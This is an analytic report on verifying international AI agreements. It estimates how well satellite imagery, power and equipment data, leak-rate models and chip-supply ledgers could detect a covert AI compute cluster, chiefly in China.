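Coverage of China is thinner. Epoch AI describes three large operating sites there in some detail: the Huawei campus and the sites covered in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The last column of the table shows each site's power divided by its computing capacity.

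| Site | Main chip | IT power | Computing capacity | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 2.1 kW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 1.8 kW |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 5.3 kW |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million H100e, based on two separate calculations that nearly agree. The three sites together hold 236,000 H100e, or about 8% of that total. This share is very rough, because ChinaTalk trusts its estimate only to within an order of magnitude and includes compute that Chinese companies use abroad. Any other Chinese sites in the catalogue would raise the share. If the detection probability is 8%, an empty result lowers a prior of 10% only to 9.3%.

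The public can also learn about a large Chinese site without satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre and switched on part of it. If the report is right, this site has more power capacity than the three in the table combined.

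The Ascend figures in the last column show that a hidden cluster of Huawei's chips would be easier to find. An Ascend cluster of 100,000 H100e would need roughly 235 to 275 MW including cooling, about twice as much as a cluster of recent American chips. A covert project with smuggled Nvidia chips would have a smaller site to hide, so an analyst's estimate of the detection probability depends partly on which chips they think the project could get.

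Coverage also goes out of date. Epoch last updated its page on Alibaba's site in July 2026, but the newest image on that page is from 22 December 2025. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, marks each date on which someone looked at a site and treats the line between two dates as inference.

### Searching without a lead

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical images are not well suited to finding data centres without a lead, because the buildings may be too generic for an analyst to recognise. However, a trained analyst can sometimes do it. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. But these companies had made no effort to disguise their buildings, and the researchers were already looking at a place where data centres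 cluster.

Searching a whole country in the same way would be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Mainland China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so a single pass would cost at least $144 million at list prices. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay those prices, but it would have to divert satellites and image analysts from other work.

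Searching in two stages would be cheaper. Free Sentinel-2 images are detailed enough to show new buildings. A hall of 200 by 100 metres covers about 200 pixels. A computer program could compare images from different years and flag new buildings of roughly the right kind, and analysts could then buy sharper images of only those. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country put up 50,000 large buildings in two years, and that the program flags 90% of data centres and 2% of everything else. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms. A recent sharp image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, so checking them all would cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars, which any major government could afford.

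The false alarms are therefore manageable in this example, and the outcome depends more on how often analysts can identify a data centre's purpose from the sharp images. If they can do so for 70% of flagged data centres, the detection probability for the whole search is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If the builders have hidden the cooling equipment and generators, and analysts can identify only 20%, the detection probability falls to 18%. Both of the program's rates are also guesses. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" at present, because a program would need many training images and would have trouble telling data centres from other industrial buildings.

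Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so imaging the whole country just once a year would probably catch a large new site partway through construction. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst could estimate the number of server rows from the layout of an unfinished floor.

Once a building has a roof, changes happen faster and are harder to see in satellite images. When Epoch AI predicts the opening of a new hall at Horinger, it allows three months after construction ends to install all the servers. If an image from March shows no suitable building, finished or unfinished, an analyst can be fairly confident that no large purpose-built cluster will be running there by September. If it shows a finished but idle hall, the image supports that conclusion only for the next few weeks.

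### Heat and radar

Hotter surfaces give off more infrared radiation. A thermal camera on a satellite measures this radiation, and an analyst can use the measurements to estimate the temperature of a roof, a chiller or a pond. Data centres give off a lot of heat. Khazna announced 100 MW on 100,000 square metres for its Ajman site, or 1 kW per square metre, about as much as the midday sun delivers on a clear day. A data centre also gives off heat at night, when its surroundings have cooled.

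Estimating megawatts from temperature is much less certain. Wind cools surfaces, and cooling towers shed much of their heat by evaporating water, so their visible surfaces warm less than those of a dry chiller. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

Most claims about thermal images of data centres come from SatVu, a company that sells such images. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises a resolution of 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings or rows of chillers. SatVu says its images can show investors when a data centre goes into operation, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. The Federation of American Scientists, which does not sell thermal images, also expects useful details to be visible at that resolution, but leaves the question to future research. Neither reports how often an analyst with thermal images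 would find an unknown data centre or mistake another building for one.

A warm building is probably in use, but its heat is weak evidence of what it is used for. Steel mills, glass factories and large cold stores are warm at night, as data centres are. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, whose computers also give off heat but can't train an AI model. A thermal image could help a great deal in checking one suspicious building, such as a supposed warehouse that gives off as much heat as a factory. Thermal images are less useful for a first search, because each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres and mainland China would take about 600,000 of them.

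Radar satellites send out microwaves and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They can help an analyst follow construction in a rainy region, where months may pass without a clear optical image. Radar images show the shape and texture of a building's exterior, but they reveal no more about its purpose than optical images of the same quality. Radar is especially useful for measuring movement. By comparing echoes from repeated passes, an analyst can detect when the ground has sunk by a centimetre or less, as it sometimes does over a new tunnel. But a deep tunnel in hard rock may cause no measurable sinking.

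### Converted factories, underground halls and small sites

A builder who moves into an existing factory doesn't need to clear land or put up a new roof, which are the easiest changes to spot in free images. xAI did this openly in Memphis, where Colossus occupies a former appliance factory. But the company had to add substations, turbines and cooling equipment around the building, and the Federation of American Scientists found these in the images. A factory that already had a large power supply and cooling towers would need fewer additions, and an analyst would have less reason to look at it again. A search that relies only on new buildings will therefore probably miss conversions, so in a country with many large idle factories, analysts also need to search for new equipment at old sites.

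Digging out an underground hall produces a lot of rock, which can show up in satellite images even though the hall's roof can't. For illustration, suppose that a 100 MW hall could fit into a quarter of Ajman's announced area, with a ceiling 10 metres high. Its builders would remove 250,000 cubic metres of rock, which would take up about 50% more space once broken. Piled 10 metres high, the broken rock would cover about five football pitches. A heap that size is easy to see even in free images, but it might equally come from a mine or a railway tunnel. Truck traffic would be a weaker sign, because removing the rock over two years would take only 30 to 40 loads a day.

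The finished hall would still need a power supply and a way to release its heat. Signs of these can be some distance from the hall, and an analyst who finds them may not connect them with a data centre. Outsiders easily saw the deep excavations at Beijing Military City but still disagree about their purpose. Images can therefore do a good deal to support a claim that nobody has dug a very large hall in a given area, but much less to support a claim that a known military tunnel contains no computers.

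Many small sites are even harder to rule out. The Federation of American Scientists limits its methods to data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities or industrial estates. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state breaking an agreement on AI training would probably spread the work over many sites. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a quantity that could contribute to a large distributed run. At the power figures used earlier, 5,000 H100s need only 5.5 to 8 MW with cooling, and twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100e.

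Spreading the chips across more sites gives the searcher more chances to find one. If each of twenty sites had a 10% chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 88%. But on average the search would find only two sites, with 10,000 H100e between them, and either could pass for an ordinary company data centre. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, since one government would probably use similar buildings and cover stories for all the sites. If the disguise either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance of finding at least one is about 10%. Analysts looking for every building with a 5 MW power supply would also have to check far more innocent buildings than if they were looking for 100 MW sites.

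For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through a narrow supply chain than hope "to detect secret data centers". They still recommend monitoring both the supply chain and data centres, under an agreement that would let inspectors visit the data centres and install cameras. A government without such access can't count the chips in a building, but it can use images to estimate how many chips the known sites hold, and it needs that estimate to work out how many are missing.

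## Electricity, equipment orders and human sources

A data centre that looks like a warehouse in satellite images still needs electricity, equipment and staff. An analyst with access to power records, suppliers' order books or people who worked on the project might find a site that was missed in the images. Nobody has published a measured detection probability for any of these sources, so an analyst who finds nothing in them has to estimate how strong that evidence of absence is from what each source could have revealed.

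### Power lines and steady loads

A running cluster of 100,000 H100e needs 110–165 MW, by the conversion used earlier. A site that draws this power from the grid needs a substation to connect it to high-voltage lines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even public satellite images show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. A builder could bury the line, but the digging would take a long time and satellites could see it. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on a buried line.

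If an analyst has checked a region and found that every heavy power line has a known customer, a large grid-powered cluster there is unlikely. Lines with a known customer are still the harder cases to judge, because a site identified as a factory, for example, may actually house a cluster.

A utility's meter records could help identify data centres, because their load is high and nearly flat, while offices and shops use much more power by day than by night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists many other sites with a flat load of 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100e: smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and big hospitals. It also cites a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, which have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and draw up to 500 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility could see the load but could not tell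 from its size that it came from AI.

A foreign government doesn't have the meter records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that it could steal grid data or use devices that measure grid activity. Data stolen from the grid's control room would be the most useful, because operators need accurate figures to balance supply and demand, whereas a state could easily falsify a customer's bill. Without such access, a foreign government can't use meter records as evidence that there is no large buildup.

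The power threshold for any such search has to fall as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in performance per watt at 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 100 MW threshold would have to drop to about 24 MW within three years.

### Next to a smelter and inside a province

A hidden site with a capacity of 400 MW and an average draw of 300 MW would hold roughly 240,000 to 360,000 H100e. It would be by far the largest user of electricity in a farming county, but in an industrial zone with a few aluminium smelters it would be one of several heavy, steady loads, and not the biggest. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW around the clock.

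A government could also take over a closed smelter and fill it with servers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent, so one may catch a site that the other misses. Here both would miss it, because the old smelter would explain both the large building and the power line. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, since several sources fail for the same reason. An analyst could still check whether trains and trucks come, because a working smelter of that size takes in about a million tonnes of alumina a year and sends out half a million tonnes of metal. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors might simply visit every smelter.

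Regional statistics are much less useful. The largest Chinese provinces each use very roughly 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, and the hidden site would use 2.6 TWh, or about 0.3% of that. If demand in such a province grew by 5% in a year, the increase would equal the consumption of fifteen such sites. A forecast accurate to within 1% could still be off by three times the site's consumption. In Hainan, an island province that uses something like 50 TWh, the site would add about 5%, which might be noticeable. In a county that uses 1 TWh, it would more than triple consumption.

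Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated. But those economists were looking for much larger discrepancies, of whole percentage points in a national economy. A government hiding a compute site also publishes the electricity statistics and can leave the site out of them. An unremarkable provincial total should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a hidden site exists.

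### Power generated on site

Koopmanschap and Barten call concealment from power monitoring "relatively straightforward" at any scale, since a builder can generate electricity off the grid. This seems right for a small site, but at a large one, off-grid generation mostly replaces evidence from the grid with other evidence. Gas turbines that deliver 300 MW at 40% efficiency burn about 1.8 million cubic metres of gas a day, which requires a substantial pipeline, and they give off more waste heat than the servers do.

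A state with a naval reactor programme might be able to power a cluster covertly, because a nuclear reactor needs no pipeline and, as Scher and Thiergart note, the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The state would still have to get rid of the heat, and it would need reactor engineers, which would increase the number of people who know about the site.

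An existing power station, one of the hiding places Wasil and colleagues list, is probably the best. It already has transmission lines, fuel deliveries and cooling towers, and the servers could take their electricity before it reaches the grid. If servers used 300 MW at a 1,000 MW station, it would send out less electricity than its fuel should produce. An analyst would need good figures for both fuel and output to notice the difference, and stations often run below capacity for ordinary reasons. A search of the grid can therefore support a claim only about grid-powered sites, and analysts would have to search separately for fuel and heat to cover sites with their own power.

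### What equipment orders could show

Builders order much of a data centre's equipment months or years before it runs, so orders could give an earlier warning than electricity use. They differ in how specific they are to AI:

- Manufacturers build large transformers to order, but smelters, solar farms and cities need them too.
- Backup generators are more telling in quantity. At 2.5 MW each, full backup for a 400 MW site takes 160 of them, far more than a hospital would buy. But a secret training site could do without most of them, because after a power cut its operators can restart the run from a saved copy of the model.
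- Ordinary chillers go into all sorts of buildings, whereas equipment that pipes liquid to individual chips mostly goes into data centres.
- Optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light for the cables between servers, are the most specific. If each chip needs two or three, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 200,000 to 300,000. A smelter needs hardly any.

Chinese companies make all four, so a Chinese project could buy them without imports that foreigners might record. Chips are different because far fewer companies can make them.

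The bigger problem is that ordinary data centres buy the same equipment, and their orders grow quickly and unevenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst expects a country to order equipment for 5,000 MW of new data centres this year, with a standard error of 1,000 MW, and raises an alarm if orders exceed 6,000 MW. The chance of a false alarm is then 16%. A hidden cluster that needs 165 MW raises the chance of an alarm only to 20%, so an analyst who starts with a 10% probability that such a cluster exists should lower it only to 9.5% if there is no alarm. A hidden buildup of 2,000 MW would raise the chance of an alarm to 84%, and the same 10% would fall to 2.1% if there were no alarm.

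So total equipment orders could help rule out an enormous buildup, but they provide almost no evidence about a cluster of 100,000 H100e. Even ruling out an enormous buildup depends on the hidden orders being added to the ordinary ones. If factories are already at full capacity, a secret project may take equipment that commercial builders would have received, leaving the total unchanged.

Analysts can learn more by matching individual orders to sites. A cold-storage company that buys 200,000 optical transceivers is worth visiting, even if the national total looks normal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents in this way, and auditing whether an organisation's cash flows add up. It treats both methods only as supplements, since a determined state could get round them. Such a state could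 order equipment through a company that has real data centres, or through the shell companies that Wasil and colleagues mention. A lack of suspicious orders is therefore weak evidence that there is no buildup, unless the analyst can account for where most of the equipment went.

### How many people would know

A secret cluster involves AI researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors developers listed for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many people who would notice something, such as construction crews and suppliers' staff.

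Hiding a data centre brings more people into the project. To build one under water, for instance, a government might have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before, whose employees would then be possible sources. But a worker who pours concrete for what they believe is a logistics centre cannot reveal its real purpose. The risk of a leak therefore depends on how many people know enough to recognise what they are working on, and a careful government will keep that number low. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over part of the engineering, which would lower it further.

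### How long large secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how quickly secrets come out. He wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon collapse, but the method applies to any secret that many people share. In his model, each of $N$ people has a small probability $p$ of giving the secret away in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough. The chance that the secret is out after $t$ years is

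$$L = 1 - e^{-t\varphi}, \qquad \varphi = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

where $\varphi$ is roughly the chance of a leak per year. To estimate $p$, he took three secrets that insiders exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | Most people involved | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
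| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. (The 2016 formula breaks down if the number of people falls over time, because the chance that the secret has already come out then appears to fall as well. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time instead. If the number stays constant, the two versions agree.)

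Applying the lowest and highest rates to a covert AI project gives the following results. The figures in brackets show the probability that such a project exists if no evidence of it emerges, starting from a prior of 10%.

| People who know | Years | Chance of a leak at the lowest rate | Chance of a leak at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 0.2% (10.0%) | 13% (8.8%) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.8% (9.9%) | 35% (6.7%) |
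| 5,000 | 5 | 10% (9.1%) | 97% (0.3%) |

Silence from human sources is weak evidence against the existence of a small, recent project at either rate. For a large, old project, it is either almost no evidence or nearly conclusive, depending on which rate is right.

Three cases are too few to settle that, and they are a biased sample. They exclude secrets that were never exposed, so the estimated leak rate may be too high. If only one in ten secrets like PRISM came out within six years, the rate from that case would be seven times lower. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but thinks his other assumptions outweigh it. For example, he counts the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as knowing about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be thirty times higher. He may be right, but the size of the bias is unknown because nobody knows how many comparable secrets have been kept.

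The cases also show that people can object for years before outsiders hear their objections. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his FBI superiors about the bureau's forensic work before he exposed it.

All three secrets were also American. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if defectors suffer little and gain a lot. Silence is evidence against a conspiracy only to the extent that the conspiracy is defectible. Someone who revealed a Chinese military project would risk far worse punishment than Whitehurst did, and their family might too, so the lower leak rates are probably more accurate for China. A foreign intelligence service can make defection more attractive by offering money, protection or a new life abroad, and it may learn a secret long before the public does.

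### Whistleblower programmes

Formal programmes try to make defection easier and more rewarding. In the United States, people who report securities fraud can receive 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and three of them shared $83 million after a case against Merrill Lynch, according to Wasil and colleagues. A state with a covert project would try to stop its employees from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, which requires the state's consent.

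Experts disagree about how much whistleblower programmes would find. Scher and colleagues rate them "very useful" for checking another country at every cluster size they consider, down to 16 H100e, but rate interviews and human intelligence only "somewhat useful". They expect many whistleblowers because they assume states would sign the agreement they propose only amid widespread fear of AI. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all these methods unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Their view seems safer, especially today, when no such agreement exists and an engineer in a secret project may believe they are serving their country.

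### Intercepted communications and classified coverage

Intercepting a cluster's data traffic would probably reveal little, because nearly all of it stays on cables inside the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect only modest, irregular traffic with the outside world, and the operators can eliminate it by disconnecting the cluster from the internet. Finding no traffic is therefore little evidence that there is no hidden cluster.

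Intercepted conversations are more promising, because managers, suppliers and officials have to coordinate for years. One careless call about a delivery could give an analyst a location to check by satellite. Sensors can then help confirm the suspicion by picking up vibrations from pumps and fans, even in an underground hall, but someone has to place them near the site.

Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But we can't tell from these cases how many violations nobody detected.

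Outsiders can't estimate how likely classified collection is to detect a hidden cluster, because an agency has to conceal which officials it has recruited and which networks it can read, or the target would cut off that access. Even *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal about how human espionage should deal with AI, makes few claims about current operations. An agency that found a hidden cluster might also say nothing publicly to protect its source, so its silence doesn't show that it found nothing.

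The agency itself is better placed to judge what a lack of evidence means, because it can test its sources on once-secret facilities that it later confirmed by other means. Outsiders don't have the results of those tests to help them judge an official's statement that there is no evidence of a hidden cluster, even if the official is telling the whole truth.

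## Counting chips from factory output to known data centres

A hidden cluster needs AI chips, and only a few factories in the world can make them. An analyst can estimate how many of these chips a country has obtained, subtract the ones whose location is known, and see how many are left. This method can also count chips in a warehouse, which a search for buildings or power lines cannot.

### The chip ledger

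An account of this kind is a chip ledger. For one country on one date, with everything in H100e,

$$R = O + I + M + V - X - L$$

where $O$ is the stock at the start of the period, $I$ lawful imports, $M$ domestic production, $V$ diverted chips that entered the country, $X$ retired chips, and $L$ chips in known places. $R$ is the unexplained remainder.

The remainder includes any hidden chips, but also chips in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued, chips in transit, and every error in the other terms, so a large one doesn't mean that anyone is hiding chips. For example, ChinaTalk's figures imply about 1.8 million H100e inside China. The three large Chinese sites that Epoch AI describes hold 236,000, which leaves nearly 1.6 million. Most of those are presumably in some of the 250 or so other Chinese AI data centres that companies have built or announced.

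Koopmanschap and Barten make a rougher count for the whole world. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently H100e, since the total comes from Epoch) to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

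This limit seems too low for a state project, because we can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. If a Chinese cloud company bought 50,000 chips and quietly lent 20,000 to the army, all 50,000 would still have a known owner. The limit applies only to a project that has to buy its chips through unknown companies.

### Few factories, but mixed production

The two main components of an AI chip are the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory dies that supply the logic die with data. A packaging plant joins them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM (Chinese firms are just starting). An analyst can therefore estimate world production from the output of a handful of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten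 also think that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because such a factory is too large and complex.

China's own industry is similarly concentrated. SMIC makes most of the advanced logic dies, and CXMT is the main company starting to make HBM. But Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's AI chips compete for SMIC's production lines with phone processors and the AI chips of a rival, Cambricon. So even an analyst who knew how many wafers SMIC processed would have to guess how many went into AI chips. If the share could be either 5% or 10%, the estimate of AI dies could be off by a factor of two.

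SMIC's total capacity is also too high to give a useful upper limit. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used them all for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Each finished chip also needs memory, and China has enough for far fewer chips, so memory supply gives a much lower limit.

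### Two estimates of China's compute

ChinaTalk's two calculations of China's compute, both from 2026, are by different authors who compared results only at the end. One adds up the supply:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
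| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The import figure relies mostly on the sellers' public accounts. Nearly half of it comes from 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with export rules. About 700,000 of the Chinese-made H100e are Huawei's. The other two rows are far less certain. ChinaTalk simulated them by repeatedly drawing inputs from ranges it considered plausible.

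ChinaTalk gives the total a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' lower and upper ends. This would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. A claim about mainland China should also exclude the rented chips, which leaves 1.8 million, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million if the errors are independent.

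These totals also depend on the unit. ChinaTalk counts each H20 as 0.15 of an H100, based on how fast each chip does arithmetic. But IFP, an American think tank, says the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model). Measured by inference speed, China's H20s alone would be equal to 1.8 million H100s. This difference matters mainly to analysts who worry about someone running millions of copies of a finished model, rather than about a secret training run.

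The other estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. ChinaTalk calculates that serving users and running other finished models takes 237,000 H100e working continuously. Since such chips are probably busy only 55% of the time, China would need 431,000. Training takes another 298 million H100e-hours a year, which implies a further 128,000 chips if each is available for 2,336 hours. In total, the observed work would require at least about 558,000 H100e.

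ChinaTalk then divides this minimum by 20%, its guess at the share of all Chinese chips that are in use at any moment, and gets 2.8 million. A share of 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million.

By ChinaTalk's own definitions, the two estimates agree less well than they seem to. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests or training runs. If only 20% of all chips are in use at any moment, the total is the compute actually running divided by 0.2. The running compute is 237,000 H100e for finished models and an average of 34,000 for training, which gives a total of about 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's answer, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million.

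The workload method can't reveal a hidden cluster, because outsiders don't observe its work. ChinaTalk allows 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems together, and has less confidence in this number than in any other. The method is more useful for setting a lower limit. If a supply estimate is well below 558,000 H100e, either it or the workload estimate is wrong. The gap of 2.2 million H100e between that minimum and the supply estimate could come from chips that are idle, in transit or hidden, or from errors in the estimates.

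### The "dark compute" claim

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a syndicated South China Morning Post article from April, suggests that China may have a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than its public reports indicate. However, the number behind this claim is public. A vice-minister of industry announced it at a press conference on 21 April, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflop (EFLOPS) is a billion billion calculations per second.

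The article compares those 1,882 exaflops with China's total in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A ratio of 6,000 implies a Top500 total of about 0.3 exaflops. But the Top500 test requires high-precision arithmetic, whereas the ministry counts the simpler calculations that AI uses, which chips can do much faster. The Star says the ministry's figure would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops by the Top500 standard. That would reduce the ratio to between 380 and 730.

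Much of the remaining gap exists because the Top500 includes only machines whose owners submit results. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines. Companies also have little reason to enter their commercial AI data centres.

The ratio changed again in June 2026, when LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, entered the Top500 with a score of 2.198 exaflops, according to The Stack. Adding it raises China's Top500 total about eightfold and lowers the article's ratio from 6,000 to about 750, or to between 48 and 92 after the adjustment for precision. Tom's Hardware reports that on a test closer to AI training, LineShine scores 3.6 times its Top500 result, while the American supercomputer El Capitan scores 9.2 times its own.

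Estimates of AI chips are a better comparison for the ministry's figure. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 989 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The ministry didn't specify the format in its announcement. If it meant 16-bit, its 1,882 exaflops equal 1.9 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China. If it meant 8-bit, they equal 950,000. Neither result suggests a vast hidden supply.

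The 16-bit match doesn't rule out a hidden cluster either, since a government could leave one out of its own total. Official totals also have gaps for ordinary reasons. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, published earlier by CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, left Hong Kong and Macau out of its total.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei accounts for the largest part of China's domestic production, and estimates of its output differ widely. US officials reportedly expected it to make at most 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues reject that number and estimate 805,000, including 653,000 of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best chip. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, their estimate is equivalent to about 550,000 H100e and the officials' figure to about 150,000. The difference of about 400,000 H100e would be enough for four clusters of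 100,000.

Epoch AI also estimates 800,000 chips for 2025, but it takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis, so its estimate is not fully independent. It expects 1.5 million chips for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e.

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei couldn't make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher largely because half of those are a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. They may be right about that, but a limit based on a scarce part is reliable only while designers can't replace the part, and an analyst who applied the HBM limit to all of Huawei's chips would have missed 750,000 of them.

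Press reports can also mislead by mixing units. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* mentions 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies. Each 910C contains two dies, so a reader who counted dies as chips could double the estimate.

### Dies and memory in storage

Much of this production used parts that Huawei had stockpiled. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. IFP says Huawei bought more than two million through shell companies. Chinese firms also acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them.

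A 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks, so the dies would be enough for 1.45 million chips and the memory for about 1.6 million. The analyst should count such parts in a ledger as the number of chips they could make, limited by whichever part runs out first, and remove them once they appear as finished chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million memory stacks left at the start of 2026, enough to make 280,000 910Cs, worth about 215,000 H100e. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production before 2026 would have used about 7.6 million of these, allowing for the 20% of chips that fail during packaging.

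This result is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share of the stacks. If Huawei got 90%, the remainder would be enough for 410,000 chips, and if it got 70%, only 150,000. Each change of ten percentage points adds or removes about 100,000 H100e, enough for a hidden cluster. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, but this too is an inference from estimated purchases and production.

Satellite images are almost no help in checking it, because stored chips take up little space, need no substation and give off no heat. A logic die for the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, and a memory stack is about the size of a fingernail. All 2.9 million dies and 13 million stacks would take up roughly 2.5 cubic metres. Even if trays and boxes increased this twentyfold, they would fit in one 12-metre shipping container.

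Turning stockpiled chip parts into working servers takes months and needs specialised plants, because the parts must be packaged and the chips tested and installed. An analyst who has ruled out a large hidden stock of finished chips, but not of parts, therefore still has some assurance that no large hidden buildup will start running in the next few weeks. That assurance is weaker if the owner can package the parts at an ordinary plant alongside commercial orders.

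### What the remainder can rule out

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst estimates a country's supply at 2.0 million H100e, give or take 200,000, and has located 1.7 million, give or take 255,000. The remainder is 300,000. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

$$\sqrt{200{,}000^2 + 255{,}000^2} \approx 324{,}000$$

so the error is larger than the remainder itself. If "give or take" means one standard error, the 95% range runs from about −335,000 to 935,000. A country can't have fewer than zero hidden chips, so the result fits anything from no hidden stock to one of 900,000 H100e.

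Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% probability that there is a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e and a 90% probability that there is none. A remainder of 300,000 is about 1.3 times as likely if the stock exists as if it doesn't, so the probability rises to 12%. If the hypothesised stock were one million instead, the same remainder would lower the probability from 10% to about 1.6%. The ledger is therefore fairly good evidence against an enormous stock, but it isn't enough to tell whether a dangerous one exists.

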